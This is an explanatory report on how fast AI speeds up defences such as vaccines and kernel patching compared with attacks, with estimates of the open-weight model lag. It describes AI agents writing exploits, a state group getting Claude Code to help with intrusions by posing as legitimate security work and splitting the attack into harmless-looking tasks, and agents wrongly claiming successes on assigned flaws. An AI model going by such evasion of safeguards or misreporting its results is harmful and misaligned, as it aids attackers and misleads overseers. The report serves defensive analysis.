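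Regulators have reviewed vaccines faster when they had already approved the *platform*, the technology shared by a family of vaccines. When Moderna adapted its Covid-19 vaccine to the Omicron variant, approval took nine weeks, according to CEPI. Regulators already knew how the company made the vaccine and had safety data on millions of people who had received the original. A new product on an unfamiliar platform doesn't have this advantage, whether or not AI is used.

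In manufacturing, the Serum Institute of India made trial doses of a Rift Valley fever vaccine in 16 days in 2025 and of a Bundibugyo vaccine in two weeks in 2026. Both vaccines use the same platform, so the factory could repeat most of a process it had practised. CEPI compares the Bundibugyo response with the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16 and finds that, for vaccines of this type, the time from the first case report to the first human dose has halved. It credits earlier research, platforms and networks that were ready to start, and doesn't mention AI.

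AI may yet help factories find good production settings sooner or spot a failing batch. It can't replace a missing ingredient, and cells take time to grow. A new factory takes years to build and approve, so most of the possible time saving depends on whether somebody paid for reserve capacity beforehand.

CEPI's most ambitious AI plan is a research system called the Pandemic Preparedness Engine. According to CEPI's *Building a global AI platform for pandemic preparedness*, it would combine data from virus surveillance, vaccine design, animal and human studies, safety monitoring and applications to regulators. That could remove many small delays between stages that no single discovery would fix. The system is still a plan, and the stages listed do not include delivering vaccines.

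The case for AI is weakest for delivery and adoption. Software can forecast demand or help a health worker answer questions in several languages, but the worker still has to reach the village, and each person has to agree to the injection. Persuading people faster isn't always good. Consent protects people from a product that officials approved in a hurry, and a campaign that used AI to wear down people's doubts could lose more trust than it gained.

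### The Linux kernel experiment

Software defences need no animal testing or factories, so they should be easier to speed up. The usual objection is that AI only finds more flaws, which the same few maintainers still have to fix. Project Glasswing's backlog supports this. OpenAI's work on the Linux kernel, published in November 2026, tests the objection more directly because the company's AI system also wrote the patches.

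In mid-October, OpenAI had groups of AI agents search the Linux kernel for flaws that would let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, which runs on Android phones, most cloud servers and a lot of industrial equipment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) gives the results.

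| Stage | Who did it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing where to look | AI agents | About 7% of the code |
| Finding possible flaws | AI agents | 2,308 in 12 hours |
| Reproducing them | AI agents | 1,724 in 30 hours |
| Writing attacks and patches | AI agents | 948 distinct flaws with a working attack, and a patch for each |
| Checking the work | OpenAI's security researchers | Every attack, patch and severity rating, before it goes to the maintainers |
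| Accepting a fix | Kernel maintainers | 61 flaws patched after ten days, with patches for 43 more in staging |
| Installing it | Distributors and users | Not part of the project |

The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws. AI shortened the stages from discovery to a first draft of a patch, which would once have needed a separate investigation for every flaw. OpenAI reported that deciding which flaws were real, and which the maintainers should see first, was now harder than finding them.

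After ten days, the kernel's maintainers had patched 61 of the 948 flaws for which patches had been prepared, or 6.4%. Some accounts treat all 948 as repaired. The Vanguard USA, for example, reported that the software's owners had patched all of the flaws. Some of the 61 repairs may also have had nothing to do with OpenAI. The company thanked other researchers for contributing their own findings, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, notes that a third of the flaws were under public discussion.

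Sixty-one repairs in ten days is still fast. PHP's maintainers needed 71 days for two flaws, although theirs were unusually awkward. AI can therefore probably speed up at least part of patching. The experiment doesn't show that AI can speed up the whole process, because it stopped before installation and the repairs were counted too early to tell how long the other 887 would take.

The agents' results needed human checking. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful attacks, but people found that 20 of these had taken control of the machine through a different flaw from the one assigned. A patch for the assigned flaw would not have fixed the flaw those attacks had used. OpenAI tightened the rules and added an independent check, which may reduce the need for human checking in later runs.

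### What happens when maintainers get the patches

Patch the Planet, OpenAI's wider programme for open-source software, gives some idea of how many prepared patches survive review. Across 41 projects, OpenAI counts 858 issues and 263 patches, 143 of which maintainers accepted. That is about 54% of the patches but only 17% of the issues. The 17% is much higher than Glasswing's figure of under 2%, partly because OpenAI pays outside specialists to write and test fixes. OpenAI also did the counting itself and covered fewer projects, so the comparison doesn't show which company's method works better.

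The security company Trail of Bits put its entire research staff on a five-day sprint early in the programme. The sprint found hundreds of issues and led to dozens of accepted patches. OpenAI has an engineer check each finding before a maintainer sees it because, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out, small teams of maintainers would otherwise get a larger backlog instead of better security. These engineers are scarce, so the programme has moved part of the bottleneck from the maintainers to people OpenAI can pay.

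Conditions differ even within the Linux kernel. In November its creator, Linus Torvalds, passed on a report that fixes were arriving faster than new bug reports in one part of the kernel, the Berkeley Packet Filter. He welcomed this but said most other areas probably hadn't reached that point (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*). In the same period, a reviewer of the kernel's memory-management code stepped down because he was spending too much time on poor AI-written patches (Tom's Hardware, *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*). Losing an experienced reviewer will also delay the good patches.

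A dispute later that month shows why maintainers don't accept everything labelled as a fix. On 24 November, Ted Ts'o, who maintains one of the kernel's file systems, sent Torvalds an update of more than 41,000 lines. It contained many bug fixes, most of them AI-generated, and arrived late in preparations for a new release. Torvalds accepted it but warned that he would ignore the next one like it. According to Linux Stans' *Why Linus Torvalds Is Furious About an AI-Heavy Linux Pull*, he objected because both people and AI add new bugs while fixing old ones. A bug that has stayed hidden for years is usually subtle, so it is easy to fix incorrectly.

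About 38,000 of those lines were in test files. Ts'o had added tests so that maintainers could check AI-generated patches more safely. This may be a better use of AI than producing more patches. A good test runs in seconds and can catch the same mistake every time. But someone has to check that it tests the right thing, and an unusual machine may still fail in a way no test covers.

PHP's 71-day delay would have been harder for AI to shorten, because the maintainers already had several possible fixes and couldn't agree on one, partly for fear of breaking existing programs. An AI system that wrote another fix in an hour would only have added to the options in dispute. It could have helped by testing each proposal against thousands of those programs, to show the team how much damage each one did. The foundation's change to majority voting might save more time than AI-written fixes or AI testing.

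### From an accepted patch to an installed one

After the kernel's maintainers accept a patch, distributors and device makers still have to include it in the versions they supply to customers. The fastest updates come from companies that control most of this process. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* reports that OpenAI's model found 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser and that Mozilla, the browser's developer, has patched them. Browsers normally update themselves, so most Firefox users need only restart the program. Google fixed 1,072 bugs in Chrome in June, and Tom's Hardware reports that Chrome has had more fixes in 2026 than in the previous eight years. Automatic updating is much older than these AI models, but it lets users benefit from faster repairs.

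*Leading items*, in the Linux publication LWN, describes a "longevity gap" in industrial systems, which can run for longer than the Linux kernel's developers support any version. The longest support period was six years, and the developers no longer offer it. AI could help a power station's operator adapt a new patch to an old kernel or predict whether the patch will break a control program. The operator still has to wait for a planned shutdown to install it, and often for the manufacturer's approval.

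AI that is better at writing patches therefore helps a Firefox user much more than a hospital with old equipment. Average patching times could fall while the slowest and most vulnerable organisations see no improvement. AI might help those organisations more by finding forgotten machines or closing unnecessary connections, because neither job has to wait for a patch.

### AI shortens the attacker's work too

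OpenAI's agents wrote an attack for each of the 948 flaws because that was the most convincing way to prove the flaws were real. An attacker could use similar agents without writing the patches. Hacking competitions have paid $20,000 to $70,000 for one attack of this kind, compared with about $1,280 in OpenAI's run. A sample of 166 attacks included ten techniques that outside experts on the kernel hadn't seen before.

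The agents succeeded despite extra protection. OpenAI adapted the system from a Google competition that uses a hardened version of the kernel with fewer places to attack. The agents took 112 hours and $32,936 to produce 21 attacks that gave full control. Google's competition accepted 26 such attacks between January and early November 2026.

An attacker also has fewer stages to complete, with no need for a maintainer's approval or a planned shutdown. An attack can be profitable even if it fails on nine computers in ten, whereas a patch that breaks one in ten is unacceptable. Attackers can also target whoever is slowest to update. Help Net Security quotes OpenAI's expectation that even less capable models may be able to write an attack once a flaw is public. Each published patch could then lead to attacks before many users are able to install it.

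People can therefore be worse off even when defence gets faster, if the warning time falls by more than the lead time. In a hypothetical case, a patch takes 100 days to reach everybody and defenders have 40 days' warning, which leaves a gap of 60 days. If AI cuts the lead time to 70 days and the warning time to five, the gap grows to 65 days. Google's researchers have warned that the number of flaws used in attacks is rising in a similar way to the number disclosed.

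The balance may be different in biology, where an attacker also has to grow, test and spread something physical, and AI can't make those stages instant either. But an attacker doesn't have to prove that a pathogen is safe or get anyone's consent, so attackers face no equivalent of the slowest stages of vaccine development.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, consider what would happen if AI systems took over much of the work of improving AI. Dangerous capabilities might arrive before the defences against them, particularly because safety is harder to measure than capability. But defenders would gain if AI became good at forecasting how and when people might misuse a model before it became good at helping them do so. The paper recommends that companies measure their progress on safety and capabilities separately, since a single figure for "AI progress"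 would hide which was ahead.

### Will the slow stages stay slow?

People disagree about how long today's bottlenecks will last. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that an invention brings benefits only after people turn it into useful products and organisations change how they work. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar delay with AI, especially where mistakes can kill people and regulators demand evidence from real use.

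Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, acknowledged in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that intelligence alone can't speed up biological or legal processes. He listed the speed of physical processes, missing data and human rules among the limits on AI. But he expected advanced AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example through better experiments or simulations. He suggested that AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He thought clinical trials take so long partly because most drugs work poorly, so researchers need a lot of evidence to detect a small benefit.

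The arithmetic for efficacy trials supports Amodei on that point, since the stronger vaccine needed about 12 cases and the weaker one about 90. But even a highly effective vaccine needs weeks or months of safety follow-up, which limits his argument. A regulator could shorten the follow-up only by accepting less evidence about side effects. AI might one day predict side effects well enough to replace some of the follow-up, but researchers would first have to compare its predictions with the results of many ordinary trials.

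Recent evidence about institutions favours Narayanan and Kapoor. The trial of an existing Ebola vaccine against Bundibugyo began more than two months after WHO's advisers recommended it, and the American government took 18 months to replace its DNA-screening framework. Smarter software could have drafted the documents sooner, but people still had to agree on them. But institutions can move faster than usual when enough is at stake. In response to Covid-19, governments paid for vaccines in advance and regulators reviewed data as they arrived.

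Chan and colleagues take a position closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's. They write that understanding a new technology and responding to it already takes years, and that this may not get faster just because AI does. Rushed decisions could also produce rules that are too broad or unenforceable. But they acknowledge that rapid progress might push governments into reforms they would otherwise put off.

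Much of the disagreement concerns how easily somebody can check an answer. Factoring large numbers matters for breaking codes, and Generous and colleagues estimate that AI agents could generate and test a thousand new methods for it in minutes for a few hundred dollars. Most attempts can fail because a success is so easy to recognise. Software attacks are also easy to check, since the agent either gains control of the machine or doesn't. A patch is harder to check because it must work on machines the developer has never seen, and a vaccine is harder still. AI will probably shorten the search for factoring methods long before it shortens vaccine development, whatever happens to its general intelligence.

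Military hardware takes especially long to field. The United States formally began building the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry nuclear missiles, in 2020. The navy should receive it in 2031, and the class should remain in service until late in the century. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. AI has made one kind of weather simulation 45,000 times faster, and Generous and colleagues, who work at or with Los Alamos National Laboratory, consider such simulations similar to those used to develop modern weapons. Faster simulation can improve a submarine's design, but shipyard workers still have to weld the hull.

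Generous and colleagues say defence planning relies on two timescales, one for building weapons and one for scientific progress, and they expect AI to put the two out of step. For instance, if AI helped another country find a way to track submarines, the United States might have to respond with ships it had designed years before. They suggest preparing several quite different weapons so that one discovery can't defeat them all, but they admit that this could start an arms race.

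## How much warning do tests of frontier models give?

Tests of frontier models usually give defenders their first solid evidence of a new danger from AI. Most frontier models are *closed*, meaning the developer keeps the parameters private and lets people use the model only through its own systems, where it can watch for misuse and ban users. AISI has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023 and has consistently found closed models to be the most capable. Open-weight models take about four to seven months to catch up, which gives defenders time to prepare. This lag is the part of Toner's adaptation buffer that researchers can measure, but serious harm can begin well before or after the lag ends.

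### How researchers calculate the lag

Testers give open-weight and closed models the same tasks, find the closed model that did about as well as the open-weight one, and subtract the release dates:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the closed model it matches

In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model called GLM-5.2. AISI gave it 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and it did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier, in February. AISI also ran it ten times on The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

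The range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the other open-weight model AISI tested. V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never led the field in hacking. V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on that network.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models that haven't all taken the same tests. On its scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matches the model to Opus 4.6 in hacking, as AISI did, but to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability. GLM-5.2 was therefore about four months behind in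 hacking and six months behind in overall ability.

The measured lag also depends on the test. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's programming between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on CAISI's own private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored well below Opus 4.6, which is older than both. A model's training data may include questions from public tests, so a lag calculated from those tests can be too short.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, used 291 tasks and ten security professionals to measure the longest hacking tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the number of hours a human expert would need. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models trail the best closed models by about the same period. If that trend holds, an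 open model can complete tasks about half as long as the best closed model can.

Estimates of the lag in general ability, rather than hacking, go back further. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives 4 to 8 months, based on other organisations' data. In May 2026, Epoch put the lag at about 4 months.

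| Estimate | What the researchers compared | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | General ability, depending on the task | 5 to 22 |
| AISI, trends report | General ability | 4 to 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | About 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| AISI, internal tests | Hacking, models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
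| Lyptus Research | Length of hacking task | 5.7 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, mainly GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| Barry, the newest | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The lag has clearly fallen since 2024, but it is less clear that it is still falling. AISI's older and newer ranges for the lag in hacking overlap, and Barry, who works at Epoch, estimates a lag at the top of the newer range.

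The measured lag can grow even if open-weight developers haven't slowed down. If a closed model suddenly leaps ahead in April and no open-weight model matches it for a while, testers will compare each new open-weight model with the closed models from before the leap. The measured lag can then grow by a month every month, until somebody releases an open-weight model that has caught up and the lag drops. AISI warned that its July estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the skills that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed in April.

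### Two tests that seem to disagree

In July 2026 AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it far behind. In November, Vals, a company that evaluates AI, found an open-weight DeepSeek model close behind one of OpenAI's restricted models.

The July test used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Models earn points for each stage of an attack they complete. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The final stage lets an attacker run any code on the target. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the leading models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 reached it on none. On The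 Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the leading models averaged 28.5.

Vals built two simulated networks. In one, a model had to break into a company through its public website. In the other, it had to break into one company to reach a second. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol met about 81% of the objectives and DeepSeek 73%.

Odds show the difference better than the scores do. The leading models' odds of success were nearly seven times Kimi K3's in July, while OpenAI's were only about 1.6 times DeepSeek's in November. The comparison is rough because ExploitBench awards partial credit and the two tests set different tasks.

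Part of the disagreement comes from the tasks Vals set. The 81% and 73% are averages over the two networks, according to the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. On the harder network, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives (87%) and DeepSeek's met 21 (68%). If both networks count equally, OpenAI's model scored about 75% on the easier one and DeepSeek's about 78%. The easier network did little to separate the models, whereas ExploitBench has difficult stages that only the best models complete.

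Vals probably didn't compare DeepSeek with the best closed model either. GPT-6 Sol was available through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for trusted security teams, but OpenAI also makes models specifically for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that the previous generation's security model was better than the general one at finding unknown flaws. OpenAI announced the next security model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November. AISI and CAISI, by contrast, compared Kimi K3 with several leading American models whose safeguards had been switched off.

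Kimi K3 may also have been unusually weak at hacking for such a capable model. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training it on answers from Anthropic's Fable, a practice called *distillation*. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would pick up general skills but few hacking skills. The accusation is unproven, but it would explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests and poorly on this one.

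Neither test measures the lag in months. A gap of 400 points on CAISI's scale equals a lag of four months if closed models improve by 100 points a month, and eight months if they improve by 50. Kimi K3's low scores are therefore compatible with a short lag. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, was the first model to complete The Last Ones. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, and Moonshot had scheduled the model's weights for release by 27 July. Measured by first success, the lag was at most 111 days, from 7 April to 27 July. Kimi K3 was still less reliable than the best closed models, which completed the network in six or seven of ten attempts.

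Both tests are small, and they are relevant to different defenders. A browser developer should pay more attention to the July result, because ExploitBench measures the ability to find a way through well-tested code. The Vals result is more worrying for a company with an ordinary, poorly maintained network. Attacking such a network with an open model is also cheap, since one attempt with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for GPT-6 Sol.

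### Anthropic's forecast

On 2 June 2026 Anthropic predicted that "many other AI companies" would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The first such model may have arrived much sooner. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Z.ai released the weights later that month.

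Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic on 29 September that comparable models "have now arrived". If GLM-5.3 counts as one, it appeared about three months after Anthropic's forecast and less than five months after Mythos Preview. In that case, the first comparable model arrived earlier than Anthropic predicted. Anthropic could still be right about "many" companies, because Fasano and colleagues describe only one and the predicted period did not begin until 2 December.

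Barry's estimate casts doubt on whether GLM-5.3 counts. It puts the model where the best closed models stood six to seven months before August, in January or February, when Mythos Preview did not yet exist. But the two accounts may describe different things. Fasano and colleagues stress that GLM-5.3 can build a complete attack without help, as Mythos Preview can, while Barry averages results from many tests. GLM-5.3 could therefore have the most worrying skill and still be well behind on average.

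Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and gains if customers think its rival's models are unsafe. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never got past Claude's. But independent evidence supports part of Anthropic's warning. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out what the fixes repaired and built attacks on six recent versions of the browser. With $1,000 of computing, it could produce an attack that reads files and steals saved passwords from anyone who opens a web page. GLM-5.3 made this ability available to anyone with enough computing power, regardless of its average score.

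Early access helped some defenders during those months. According to a study summary reproduced by Mediafax, 13 large American companies in Project Glasswing disclosed about 120% more flaws than would be expected from the record of 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not join. Compared with 26 large companies outside China, the gain was only about 40%. The second comparison is probably fairer because the firms are more alike, but Anthropic chose the participants, so neither is a proper experiment. The study also didn't count how many of the flaws were repaired.

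### When the warning is shorter than the lag

The months between a closed model's release and the arrival of an open-weight equivalent give no warning if attackers can misuse the closed model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming tool, against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The group told the model that it was doing legitimate security work and divided the attack into tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic banned the accounts once it noticed them, but by then the victims had lost data.

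Theft could end the warning just as early. Someone who copies the parameters of a closed model gets all its capabilities at once and can remove its safeguards. How much time defenders have then depends on how well the developer protects its computers, which the hacking tests don't measure. A theft may also stay secret, so defenders could keep counting on months of preparation time they no longer have.

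Even without misuse or theft, the warning can start late because a test misses a skill. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex could manage 3.1-hour tasks when allowed to process two million tokens (short pieces of text), and 10.5-hour tasks when allowed ten million. On Lyptus's trend, models take about ten months to improve that much, longer than most estimates of the lag. A tester using the lower limit could therefore report a skill long after models had it.

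After GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy network, AISI said its findings should be "read as a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Both models did original security research on their own, which AISI had not seen a model do before. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every attempt at the network, so the skill went from absent to reliable with no partial successes to alert the testers.

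AISI reported the Zero Energy result on 1 December 2026. In July it had estimated that open-weight models lag frontier models by four to seven months, which suggests that an open-weight model might match the result between April and July 2027. But the older GPT-6 Astra already had the skill, so the four to seven months should start earlier. Anyone planning to finish a defence by July 2027 would be taking a large risk.

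Average scores can also make an open-weight model look safer than it is. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. At that rate, if attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 22 times has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Low prices make repeated attempts affordable. AISI estimates that a full run on that network costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.6, although V4-Pro didn't get nearly as far. Repeated attempts would be riskier on a real network, where failures can set off alarms, than on The Last Ones, which has no alarms and nobody monitoring it.

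### When the warning is longer than the lag

A downloaded model doesn't cause harm until somebody uses it successfully, and early attempts have often failed. Palo Alto Networks watched a Chinese criminal let an AI agent running on DeepSeek choose and attack targets by itself. According to Punto Informatico's *Agente AI con DeepSeek usato per colpire server vulnerabili*, the agent found 84 servers running one program and fetched a published attack for a flaw in that program, but couldn't make it work. It then tried another program and failed again. The criminal got nothing from the agent, although it did in minutes what would normally take a person many hours.

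Soon after Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, criminals on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help with hacking. Jason Baker, a consultant at GuidePoint Security, thought many of the AI-written attacks seen in real use "just aren't that good right now" (GuidePoint Security's *China's new open source model accelerates AI hacking threat*).

Equipment can be another obstacle. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. An attacker would have to rent specialised machines, which costs money and may leave records, or use a smaller and probably weaker model.

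These obstacles delay less skilled criminals much more than states. The group that misused Claude Code in 2025 already knew which organisations it wanted to attack and included experienced hackers who could complete the attacks. A capability test measures what a model can do for attackers, but not how many attackers there are or what they want. Defenders need intelligence services and police to find that out, and the answers will differ between a bank and a village school.

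In biology, the obstacles are larger because an attacker has to handle living material. In February 2026, Hong and co-authors published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together represent the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The main measure was the share of people who completed all the core tasks, which was 5.2% in the AI group and 6.6% in the internet-only group. The difference was not significant.

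A null result from a trial like this doesn't rule out a useful effect, because so few people succeeded. The percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. By a rough calculation, those numbers are consistent with anything from AI being a serious hindrance to AI nearly doubling the success rate. The AI group also did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant.

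The participants used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. The trial is good evidence that those models didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists within a few weeks. It provides much less evidence about the models of late 2026, or about people who already have laboratory training and need help with one difficult step.

In AISI's own experiment, people without a scientific background wrote plans for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan, compared with those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This looks more worrying than the result from Hong and co-authors, who tested whether people could do the work, but writing a plan is only the first part of it. Anyone who estimated warning time from AISI's result alone would probably expect harm from novices too early.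 Ignoring the result would also be a mistake, because somebody with good laboratory skills might lack only the plan.

### How long is the lag in biology?

Nobody has published an estimate of the lag in biology comparable to AISI's four to seven months for hacking. AISI tested closed models on biology and found that the best ones did up to 60% better than PhD-level biologists on open-ended questions and up to 90% better at helping people fix failed experiments. They still struggled to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish. To estimate a lag, AISI would have to test open-weight models on the same tasks and find out which closed models they match.

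CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2 would answer sensitive biology questions, but not whether its answers were right. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, which shows that its safeguards are weaker. An open-weight model with weak safeguards could still be bad at biology and give a criminal a convincing plan that doesn't work.

General science tests provide some indirect evidence. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and three leading closed models scored 91% to 96%. On harder questions at the level of international science olympiads, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and the closed models scored 79% to 83%. The gaps are small, but GPQA Diamond is too easy to separate the best models, and neither test involves laboratory work.

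AISI's trends report covers models released up to October 2025. If the general lag of four to eight months applies to biology, a rough guess is that open-weight models might have matched those models' biology skills between February and June 2026. The lag could be longer if open-weight developers train on the answers of closed models whose classifiers block dangerous biology, as The Decoder suspects happened with hacking. It could be shorter because biology depends heavily on published knowledge that any developer can collect.

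For specialised tools, there may be no lag. Wittmann and colleagues got past DNA screening with an open-source tool, so the screening companies had no head start from a period of restricted access. Tests of closed chatbots would not have warned them either.

The lag in biology is harder to estimate because AISI doesn't publish the details of its most sensitive tasks, which could help somebody planning an attack. Outside researchers therefore can't run those tasks on a new open-weight model the week it appears, the way they can run ExploitBench.

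## Which AI-enabled threats come suddenly and which build up slowly?

People call an AI-enabled threat sudden for two reasons. The capability may appear in a jump, so that one generation of models can't do something and the next can, and defenders lose months in which they could have seen it coming. Or the threat may have a fast *onset*, meaning that serious harm follows soon after its first sign, which leaves defenders less time to respond. A threat can have either feature without the other.

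| | Serious harm follows quickly | Harm builds up slowly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability appears in a jump | A new model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and criminals use them within days | A new tool copies anyone's voice from a short recording, and fraud grows for years as criminals learn to use it |
| Capability improves gradually | AI gets a little better each year at helping with laboratory work, until somebody releases a virus that spreads worldwide in weeks | AI does more of the work of junior staff each year, and firms hire fewer of them |

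In the virus example, defenders could have years of notice from tests of the capability but almost none from the outbreak itself. They would have to start work while the capability is still developing, before any outbreak.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the best-documented candidate for a sudden jump. AISI ranks the results of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. But on 4 June the head of an industry body told the US Congress that the newest models' hacking skills did "not represent an unexpected jump in capability". The two sides mostly relied on different measurements.

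AISI's trend comes from a set of short hacking tasks. AISI measures task length as Lyptus Research does, but requires a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks at that rate. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing by a factor of 2.8 a year. By February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 a year.

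AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. The test can't measure how much better, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time. AISI doesn't know whether the two models were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

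The published trend may have understated how quickly models were improving, because AISI let each model process only 2.5 million tokens per task to keep old and new models comparable. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the limit to 50 million lengthened the tasks that the best models could complete from about two hours to 14, and made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. At that rate, a doubling time of 4.7 months would shrink to just under three. The small limit doesn't explain why Mythos Preview beat the trend, because the other models had the same limit. But anyone who planned around the published trend probably expected such models to arrive later than they did.

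The Last Ones is a 32-step test set in a simulated company network. Opus 4.6, the best model before April, completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 also finished in three of ten. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished six times, and in three of ten attempts it completed a second network, built around industrial equipment, that no earlier model had completed.

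Whether this looks like a jump depends on what is counted. The average number of steps rose by about 38%, while the number of complete attacks went from none to three in ten. Steady improvement can produce both results. If an attack needs 32 successful steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish 0.9³², or about 3%, of its attempts. At 95% per step it will finish 19%, and at 98% it will finish 52%. The formula doesn't describe The Last Ones exactly, because its steps aren't equally hard and a model can retry them, but it does explain why tracking steps could reveal a trend even if the first complete attacks came as a surprise. Neither count shows how the models would do against a well-defended company, because nobody was defending the network.

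In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony for the Frontier Model Forum, Meserole (2026) makes the case against a jump. He cites SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. In early 2025, when the best models scored roughly 60%, a group of researchers predicted a score of 87% for early 2026. Anthropic then reported 93% for Mythos Preview, while other leading models scored around 80%. Meserole considers 93% only slightly above the forecast. But scores can't exceed 100%, which leaves little room for a jump to show. Mythos Preview failed about 7% of the tasks, compared with about 20% for the others, so it failed roughly two-thirds fewer. Programming is also a different skill from hacking, though the two are related.

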